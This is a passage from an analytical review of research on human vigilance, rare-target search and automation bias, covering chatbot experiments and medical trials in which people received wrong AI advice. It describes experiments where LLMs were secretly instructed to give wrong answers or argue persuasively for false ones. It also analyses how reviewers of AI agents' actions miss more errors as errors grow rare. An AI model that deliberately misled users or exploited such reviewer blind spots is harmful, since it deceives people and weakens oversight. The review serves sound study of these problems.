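Brian Shackel took part in a 1952 version of the test on several nights without sleep, and his scores didn't fall. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, he paced the room, counted the clicks, and pressed the button when the pointer was a space further on than it should have been. This was usually soon enough, because the test allowed 15 seconds to respond. The operators Bainbridge described could write down a reading without noticing what it was, but Shackel knew from his count where the pointer should be, so he could tell when it had jumped.

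Later researchers have questioned both the size of the decline and its cause. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. With stationary signals, such as a spot of light, detection declined only slightly, and almost all of the decline occurred in about the first 35 minutes. The decline was larger with moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed this to tired eyes. None of the studies met Teichner's original standards. Most gave people very little practice, and few properly measured how well people detected the signals when fresh. In some, people did much better during the watch than in the test beforehand.

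*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute over the decrement's cause to the early 1960s. Some experiments found that watchers became worse at telling signals from non-signals, mainly when events came quickly. Others found that watchers only became more reluctant to report a signal.

Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that the watcher sometimes isn't attending at all. Correct detections and false alarms should then both fall by about the same proportion. Suppose the reviewer of permission prompts at first blocks 8 of 10 dangerous commands and 10 of 100 harmless ones. If this reviewer starts approving three prompts in eight without reading them, the figures fall to 5 of 10 and about 6 of 100. It would take a lot of data to distinguish this from a reviewer who reads everything but has become more reluctant to block. The difference matters because telling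 people to be more suspicious does nothing for the prompts they don't read.

Mackworth's curve may not apply to complicated work. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, people watched three displays at once and got worse from the first signal. A person reviewing an AI agent's code could show either pattern, or neither.

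The pace of the work has a more consistent effect. People detect fewer of the signals when events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. An assistant that doubles the number of drafts a reviewer must read in an hour could therefore make each check less reliable, even if the drafts are no more likely to be wrong.

### Rare targets

Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed them, whereas an AI's answer stays on the screen for as long as the reader likes. In this respect, checking the answer is more like examining an X-ray or a baggage scan, and radiologists and airport screeners still miss things.

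One reason is that their targets are so rare. Screening mammography in North America finds about three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas laboratory searches traditionally had a target in at least half of the images. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues made targets rare in the laboratory, people became much more likely to miss them. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards.

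Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The same paper cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Those two rates can't be attributed to rarity alone, because a tumour may also be faint and a weapon may be well hidden.

Simple remedies have mostly failed. Wolfe's group tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that helped was mixing in bursts of images during which targets were common and people found out whether they were right, but it also led to more false alarms.

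Researchers haven't settled why rarity has this effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. They attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in how much evidence people want before they report a target. This is much the same disagreement as the one over Mackworth's clock.

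### What happens when the AI improves

For someone checking an AI's work, the errors are the targets, so a better AI makes the targets rarer. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 outputs from an AI that gets 20% of them wrong, and misses 10% of the errors. The 10% is an assumption, meant to represent a reviewer who does well when errors are common. Suppose a new version then gets only 5% wrong, and the reviewer starts missing 40% of the errors, the published rate for rare targets.

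| AI's error rate | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Share the reviewer misses | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 10% | 180 | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 40% | 30 | 20 |
| 1% | 10 | 40% | 6 | 4 |

The new AI makes a quarter as many errors as the old one, but the same number get past the reviewer. A firm that had measured the reviewer's performance on the old AI would have expected only five to get through.

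The third row shows that this needn't continue. If the AI improves again and the reviewer still misses 40% of errors, only four get through. Even if the reviewer missed 95%, an average of 9.5 would get through, still fewer than 20. A better AI will usually mean fewer errors in the finished work, but the reviewer goes from catching 180 errors in 1,000 outputs to catching six, for the same amount of reading.

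This also affects whether a check is worth doing. In the checking inequality, a better AI lowers p, the chance of an error, but through the low-prevalence effect it can also lower d, the chance that a check finds an error when there is one. Between the first row and the second, p falls to a quarter of its value, while the overall chance that a check finds an error falls to a sixth, from 18% to 3%.

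The 40% itself may not apply to AI output. It comes from untrained people looking for things they could recognise on sight. A wrong figure in a contract summary looks just like a right one, and a reader may have to open the contract to find it. People might miss more errors of this kind however common they are, in which case rarity could not raise the miss rate as much. But a lawyer who knows which clauses usually cause trouble might check those first and miss very few errors.

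Experiments could directly measure how well reviewers catch errors in AI output by planting some, but the planted errors would have to be rare. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who first practise with frequent signals detect more in later tests, even when signals are then rare. A reviewer who has just spent an hour finding planted errors in every third answer may therefore do better for a while than one who has spent a month reading answers that were nearly all correct.

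## Experiments with chatbots that give wrong answers

Experimenters can plant errors in a chatbot's answers during something close to ordinary conversation. Shaw and Nave, who describe AI as a third system of thinking, did this with short reasoning puzzles. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people and preregistered them, meaning they recorded their predictions and planned analyses beforehand.

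Each puzzle had a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

Each puzzle appeared beside a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which people could use or ignore. Under hidden instructions, the model gave the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. It behaved normally on other topics. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues that such experiments need a real, optional chatbot, because experimenters who just show people a made-up AI answer can't see whether anyone would have asked for it.

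### Following right and wrong answers

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. The 121 who worked without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The other 238 got 71.0% right when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. The last two figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When they opened it, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

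When people opened the chat and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. This overstates the harm, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall. People opened the chat on 52.8% of puzzles, and if the wrong answers affected only those puzzles, they lowered accuracy on them by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. On that assumption, only about 27 of every 100 wrong answers people received led to a mistake they would otherwise have avoided.

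The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, 11.7 points higher than those who didn't, but their accuracy, averaged over right and wrong advice, was only about 5 points higher. Confidence didn't fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and adopted more of its wrong answers, while people who did better on a short intelligence test adopted fewer.

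### The break-even point

These results are sometimes hard to square with the fact that access to the chatbot raised average accuracy. The gain when it was right (25.2 points) was larger than the loss when it was wrong (14.3 points). If a is the share of answers the AI gets right, access helps on average when

a × 25.2 > (1 − a) × 14.3

which means a must be above 14.3 / 39.5, or about 36%. This assumes that people go on using the chatbot in the same way whatever its accuracy.

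Someone who copied every answer would benefit only if the chatbot was right more often than they were, which for the average participant means more than 45.8% of the time. The actual break-even point was lower, mainly because participants rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, although they were not good at telling the two apart.

Most chatbots in use today are right far more than 36% of the time on questions like these, but the average conceals differences between people. Someone who would get 90% right alone does worse by copying every answer from a chatbot that is right 85% of the time. Errors may also matter more than right answers. If each mistake the chatbot causes does five times as much harm as an extra right answer does good, the break-even point rises from 36% to 74%.

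An AI with a good overall record can also be poor on a particular subject. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time overall but only 20% of the time on tenancy law. If the gains and losses were the same as in the experiment, access to the assistant would lower users' accuracy on tenancy questions by about 6 points, and a user who knew only its overall record would have no reason to expect this.

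### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people in a hurry did not rely on the chatbot more, although the researchers had expected them to. The 485 participants could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure cut accuracy on the unaided puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people in a hurry opened the chat slightly less often (on 49.9% of puzzles, against 53.9%) and adopted about the same share of its wrong answers (72.3%, against 74.6%).

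Even under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when the chatbot was correct, compared with 46.9% for people working alone with no time limit. When the chatbot was wrong, they got 12.1% right. Some of those mistakes may have been unfinished answers, since running out of time counted as a mistake.

The third experiment tested 450 people online. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each puzzle they got right, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers (92.2%, against 87.6%), so they were more selective and not just less trusting.

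But they also did much better without the chatbot, and this changes the comparison:

| Group | Correct without chatbot | Correct when chatbot was right | Correct when chatbot was wrong | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

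People who received pay and feedback adopted fewer wrong answers. Yet when the chatbot was wrong, they scored 18.7 points lower than when working alone, compared with 11.7 points lower for the other group. Their scores had further to fall because they got more answers right on their own. Each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. Still, the break-even point rises as people get better at the task themselves, so it clearly isn't a fixed property of people or chatbots.

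The experiment always combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them made people more selective.

### Learning from an adviser's record

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an LLM, and answered those five again. The researchers told the adviser to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether right or wrong.

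In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the experimenters counted how often participants switched answers.

| Participant's view of the last question | Feedback after each answer | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: never right |
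|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Sure and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 2, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. In Experiment 3, the adviser that had always been wrong was more persuasive, 48% to 38%, though this difference could be due to chance.

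Many of the switches in Experiments 1 and 2 are unsurprising, because Jones and colleagues chose a question the participant had been unsure about. They estimated that about 40% of participants would have switched just by guessing again. Experiment 3 was a harder test because the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and only about 3% would have switched by chance.

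In Experiment 3, feedback cut switching from 48% to 21% when the adviser had always been wrong, but raised it from 38% to 67% when the adviser had always been right. Since the adviser's last answer was false in every case, feedback made people easier to mislead if the adviser had a good record. It showed them how reliable the adviser had been, which is useful on average, but not whether the last answer was true.

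People without feedback noticed some errors. During the first four conversations of Experiment 2, advisers that argued for wrong answers persuaded 53% of the people who disagreed with them, compared with 83% for advisers that argued for right ones. Participants also rated the always-right adviser as less often mistaken. But they didn't apply what they had noticed to the last question, and could reject one claim as false yet still trust the adviser's next one.

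Prior knowledge gave people some protection against wrong answers. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when participants were 90% confident beforehand, LLM advisers were about 17 points more persuasive arguing for the truth than against it. At 50% confidence, the difference was about 1 point. People mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, so prior knowledge would give them little protection in most daily use.

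### AI and human advisers

In Experiment 4, some participants had an LLM as their adviser and others had another participant, and everyone got feedback. Across all the conversations, people settled on the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The difference was larger the first time an adviser disagreed with them (83% to 50%), so the LLM was persuasive even without a good record.

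The LLM probably argued better than the human advisers, so this doesn't show that people defer to an adviser because it is a machine. Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their adviser was an LLM or a human. Nearly all of those with an LLM guessed correctly, but about half of those with a human also thought they were talking to an AI, and that half switched about as often as the others with a human adviser. The LLM wrote messages about four times as long as the humans' and used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Human advisers also had to argue against their own opinion about half the time, and often invented false reasons for true answers.

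Participants sided with an LLM in the last disagreement 90% of the time if it had a perfect record, and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. A correct answer may not improve a person's reputation much if the explanation is poor.

### Why daily use provides so little feedback

In the experiments with feedback, a screen showed the correct answer right after each conversation. Outside the laboratory, a user may learn the truth late or never. The tenant who gave 30 days' notice found out only when the extra rent was due. An applicant who sends a cover letter recommended by an assistant and hears nothing back may not know whether the cause was the letter, their experience or the number of rivals. Someone who asks why an old friendship ended can't look up the answer.

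Users do get some feedback. A programmer whose code crashes knows within seconds that something is wrong. But code can also run without crashing and give the wrong total, so even programmers mostly learn about the errors that are easiest to see. The errors they miss can then improve the AI's reputation, as the theory of checking predicted.

Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in LLM advisers usually started high and that they lost it through bad experiences, rather than building it up through good ones. However, each participant had only five short conversations with an adviser. Over months of use, people might learn more from small clues that the experiments left out, or they might become less careful.

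### Difficult tasks and invented facts

People might judge an AI by the kind of errors it makes as well as the number. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

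Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, a chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants therefore reacted weakly to the errors, lowering their bids by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20. They also bid much too little for the best version. Some may have doubted their ability to write instructions for the tool, which would partly explain the low bids.

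Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people more than errors on complex ones, because a tool that fails at easy tasks is hard to predict. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that chance could explain. Seeing an AI fail at a simple task may therefore not make users especially wary of it on other tasks, at least when it draws the complex diagrams correctly.

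Difficulty had a clearer effect in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, greater difficulty went with more accurate final answers. Difficulty may help because people who struggle with a question keep working on it and are more likely to notice a problem. Greater trust in chatbots went with less accurate final answers when the first answer was wrong, but it helped when the chatbot was right.

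Most errors outside the laboratory are plausible false details in longer texts, often called hallucinations, rather than wrong answers to puzzles. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* studied 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted false information in the chatbot's replies. Participants who kept the falsehoods out of their work tended to read the task carefully first and to edit whatever they pasted. Those who let them through often skipped the careful reading and copied whole sections.

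Some of the second group hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but then accepted the false information anyway. Asking may have felt like checking, but it didn't verify the information. People probably let errors through less often outside the study, because the experimenters set time limits that made the chatbot necessary. The difference between careful and careless users is therefore more informative than the overall rate.

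People may also be satisfied with a tool that misleads them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people chose between cars using either ordinary search or an LLM that sometimes gave false product information. People preferred the LLM even when it led to less accurate decisions. A company that judged its assistant by customer satisfaction could miss the problem.

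### Would people do better outside the laboratory?

Shaw and Nave's experiments used trick questions, like the bat-and-ball puzzle, that hardly anyone asks a chatbot. Such puzzles may overstate how readily people accept wrong answers, because the planted answer agreed with a hunch they already had. But the puzzles may also understate it, because anyone could check the chatbot's answer with a little arithmetic, whereas a date in a trip plan has to be looked up. The experiments with films, physics questions and travel plans suggest that the problem isn't confined to trick questions, though none of them shows how large it is in ordinary work.

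A more serious concern is that the chatbots were wrong so often. Shaw and Nave's was wrong half the time, far more than a current model would be on the same puzzles. If people adopt 80% of the wrong answers they see, then out of every 1,000 answers they would adopt 400 wrong ones from a chatbot that is wrong half the time, and 16 from one that is wrong 2% of the time. The experiments are therefore poor evidence of how many errors people accept in a normal week.

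Experiments in which chatbots often give wrong answers may understate the share of errors that people would accept from a better model, because frequent errors could put participants on their guard. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this happens only when people get feedback, since without it they trusted good and bad advisers about equally. Nothing in these results implies that people would catch a larger share of a better model's errors.

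The advisers in those experiments were also trying to win an argument. They abandoned their position in only 4% of conversations. When they did, people who had disagreed with them adopted the advisers' answer 8% of the time, compared with 71% when the advisers kept to their position. An ordinary chatbot that unintentionally gives a wrong answer might back down more readily, but that would help only if the user objected first.

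The last objection is that participants had little reason to care. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) is the best test of this objection and the closest study so far to a replication of Shaw and Nave's work. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

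In one experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In another, they declined 44% without AI and 3% with it. When nothing was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it, yet their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6. Even when the advice appeared automatically, people declined only 1% of questions, compared with 35% without it.

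In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They could decline to answer at no cost, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In the first of these experiments, people without AI got about 33% right and 46% wrong, a loss of about 8 cents over the six questions. People with AI got 17% right and 81% wrong, a loss of about 38 cents.

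The money made people more careful. They asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and on 4.53 instead of 5.27 when the experimenters reminded them of the stakes before every question. With those reminders, people who had AI got 16% of questions right instead of 11%, but people without it got 27%. The sums were small, although the 60 cents for a perfect score was more than the base pay of 30 pence. Larger stakes might have a larger effect.

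Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. We think it could have been, because the participants didn't know the advice was usually wrong and nobody told them after each question. Someone who has usually found chatbots to be right could sensibly trust one over a vague memory of a film. Newer models would often have justified that trust. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash got most of these questions right, though all three failed on the hardest. The experiments do establish that people gave up correct answers they would otherwise have reached, and that moderate payments only partly prevented this.

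They also help to interpret Shaw and Nave's combination of pay and feedback. Pay alone had a modest effect on the film questions, while feedback alone had a large one on the physics and logic questions. Feedback may therefore account for most of the combination's effect, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

These experiments don't show how often people would look up an answer they doubted, as they could at home, and this limitation is harder to get around. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Jones and colleagues excluded people who admitted to it. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone looked up an answer. Similarly, nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether people doubted it or tried to check it.

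## Trials with doctors and other professionals

The people in those chatbot experiments had no special knowledge of logic puzzles or football uniforms. Professionals might catch far more of a machine's errors, because they have more training and more at stake. A radiologist, for example, has trained for years to read mammograms, and a mistake can kill a patient. Researchers have tested this possibility with doctors, nurses and medical students, mostly on simulated cases.

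### Experience and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
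|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to read the mammogram correctly, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. All three experience groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases its AI gets right would learn little about which of them could catch the AI's errors.

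Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Such errors lead to needless biopsies rather than missed cancers.

The experiment didn't measure the radiologists' accuracy without AI suggestions. But even when the AI suggested the correct rating, they chose a different one about a fifth of the time, and they would probably have done no better alone. If so, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by at most about 60 percentage points for the inexperienced group and 37 for the very experienced group, and possibly by much less.

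A smaller experiment on brain scans did include a baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% of the time with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

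Experience seems to have protected these readers completely, at least from false alarms. Some of the alarms were for harmless variations in the shape of an artery, which an experienced reader has seen many times. But each group gave only 30 ratings under each condition. With nine readers in total, that probably means three people per group, and three other experts might have done worse.

Those were commission errors. The AI can also cause omission errors by failing to mark something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the radiologists' detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This supports the theory that automation bias works through attention, since the radiologists weren't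 studying the cancer and then siding with the AI. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a radiologist who has already decided to trust the AI will also stop looking sooner.

### Twenty hours of AI training

Radiologists trained to read mammograms may know little about how AI fails. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors from several institutions in Pakistan who had been taught about this in a 20-hour course, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

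Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with the usual reference materials. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

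Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given the altered advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted gap was larger, at 18.3 points, for doctors' top-ranked diagnosis, which was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time with the altered advice.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's cases had correct advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the overall gap of 14 points came from a gap of about 28 points on the three altered cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those doctors, the gap among them on the altered cases was about 40 points.

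Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the harm of wrong advice relative to correct advice, not relative to no advice. Suppose that on the altered cases, doctors with correct advice scored 85% and doctors with wrong advice scored 57%. The trial can't show whether doctors working alone would have scored 80%, in which case wrong advice lowered scores by 23 points and correct advice raised them by only 5, or 60%, in which case wrong advice lowered scores by only 3 points and correct advice raised them by 25.

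An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, did have a group without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review by Sánchez (2026), physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If correct advice helped the doctors in Pakistan as little, most of their 14-point gap was real harm. But Goh's physicians seem to have made little use of GPT-4 even though it outscored them, and the doctors in Pakistan, who had 20 hours of training, may have benefited more from it.

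The trial by Qazi and colleagues also can't show whether the training helped. Every participant had taken the course, so untrained doctors might have done just as badly or much worse. It does show that doctors who have taken such a course and are free to ignore the AI can still be misled. A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested the addition of a behavioural nudge with 72 similarly trained physicians.

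### How many errors would doctors make anyway?

In the experiments in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), both the 68 novice and the 12 experienced physicians made more wrong diagnoses with incorrect AI advice than with no advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial in which 13 Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it also listened and produced diagnoses, but the doctor never saw them. The researchers could use these 120 consultations to count how often doctors agreed with the AI's mistakes by coincidence, and so estimate how much worse doctors did when they saw its mistakes.

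When the AI's main suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was wrong and hidden, the two still matched in 19 of 47 (40%), because doctors sometimes made the same error on their own. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounted for only about 17 of the 57 percentage points, and with so few cases even this difference could be due to chance.

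The coincidences were common because the errors were the AI's own mistakes, not planted ones, on cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. An illness that looks like another can fool both a doctor and an AI. Planted errors may be less similar to the ones a doctor would make, so experiments that use them could overstate the harm that an AI's natural errors do. But if a doctor and an AI tend to make the same mistakes, the doctor isn't much use as a check on the AI.

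Overall, the assistant helped. After adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. However, the doctors without AI couldn't look anything up, as they could in a real clinic, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these simulated studies. In it, 223 physicians and nurses judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated, meaning softened and damaged by moisture. They made 1,338 decisions, first alone and then with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong.

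The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high after a correct recommendation as after a wrong one. Someone who is right 40% of the time after a wrong recommendation (odds of 2 to 3) would be right about 87% of the time after a correct one (odds of 20 to 3), which is about twice as often, not ten times. This is still a very large effect, and larger than that of any personal characteristic the researchers measured. Doing well in the unaided phase multiplied the odds by 2.4, and long work experience by 1.9. Trust in AI had no significant effect after adjusting for the other factors.

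Having the AI made no clear difference on average compared with working alone. In the same group's 2024 study of this task, half of the recommendations were wrong. If that was also true here, the gains from correct advice roughly cancelled the losses from wrong advice, and a more accurate system would probably have helped on average.

### What kind of expertise helps

*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) examined who follows wrong advice. Its 210 nurses and physicians each saw six AI recommendations, three of which were wrong. The researchers had not warned them that the AI could be wrong. Participants with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, and those without it agreed with 46%. Younger and older participants hardly differed (38% and 40%).

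Agreeing with wrong advice may not mean deferring to it here, because a wound is either macerated or not, and anyone who answers wrongly after wrong advice agrees with it even if they ignored it. People with wound training would therefore agree with fewer wrong recommendations just by making fewer mistakes. The researchers partly allowed for this by adjusting for how well each person had done alone, and wound training still reduced agreement with wrong advice by about 12 points. The training may have helped people trust their own judgement when the AI disagreed, or the six images they assessed alone may have been too few to measure their skill properly.

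The study therefore suggests that skill at the specific task matters more than age. It also helps explain the different results for experience, because a doctor can work for 20 years and see very few wounds.

Some experiments find much smaller effects than the mammogram experiment did. Students are also more vulnerable than qualified staff. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants committed to an answer about X-ray images before they saw the AI's answer. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. Answering first probably made participants harder to sway than radiologists whose software displays its output along with the image.

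People with less expertise also tend to gain more when the AI is right. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), LLM suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. This makes it hard for a hospital to decide who should use an AI, because the staff who would benefit most are also the least able to notice its errors.

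Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found something similar with 185 second-year medical students, who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26, and the weakest students gained the most. Part of the weakest students' gain may be a statistical artefact, because some students who score badly on a first attempt are unlucky and would do better on a second even without a chatbot.

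Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both rated the chatbot as more influential than did those whose accuracy didn't change. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments to test whether practising physicians would discover an AI's errors from their patients' results. The AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as either highly sensitive or hardly sensitive to a treatment that worked equally well for everyone. The physicians treated one patient after another and saw the results, but they generally went on trusting the AI. In the second experiment, the treatment didn't work at all, and the physicians failed to notice that either.

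In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made people much better at judging an AI adviser, but that feedback was the right answer, shown on a screen. These physicians had to infer the AI's error from a series of patients. Doctors in practice usually have to do something similar, and it is often harder because a patient may recover without treatment or never come back.

### A chatbot in two busy hospitals

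A large trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors were copying from an AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covered 111 specialists and 2,069 patients or accompanying relatives at two hospitals in western China. About two thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot on a phone for around three and a half minutes before seeing the doctor. The chatbot then wrote the doctor a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the remaining patients, doctors received only the patient's age and sex.

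Doctors spent an average of 15 seconds reading the chatbot's report. Their consultations lasted 3.14 minutes when patients had used the chatbot on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes when they hadn't used it at all.

To look for copying, the researchers took 876 of the doctors' clinical notes and trained a program to tell which ones came from consultations with a chatbot report. The program did no better than chance. The number of diagnoses, tests or treatments that doctors recorded also did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that the doctors did not directly adopt AI content.

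It is good evidence that doctors didn't copy the reports wholesale. However, the researchers had deliberately made copying difficult by showing the report only on the patient's phone, so a doctor would have had to retype it. The result might be different in a hospital that put the same report into its record system, next to an empty box for the doctor's notes.

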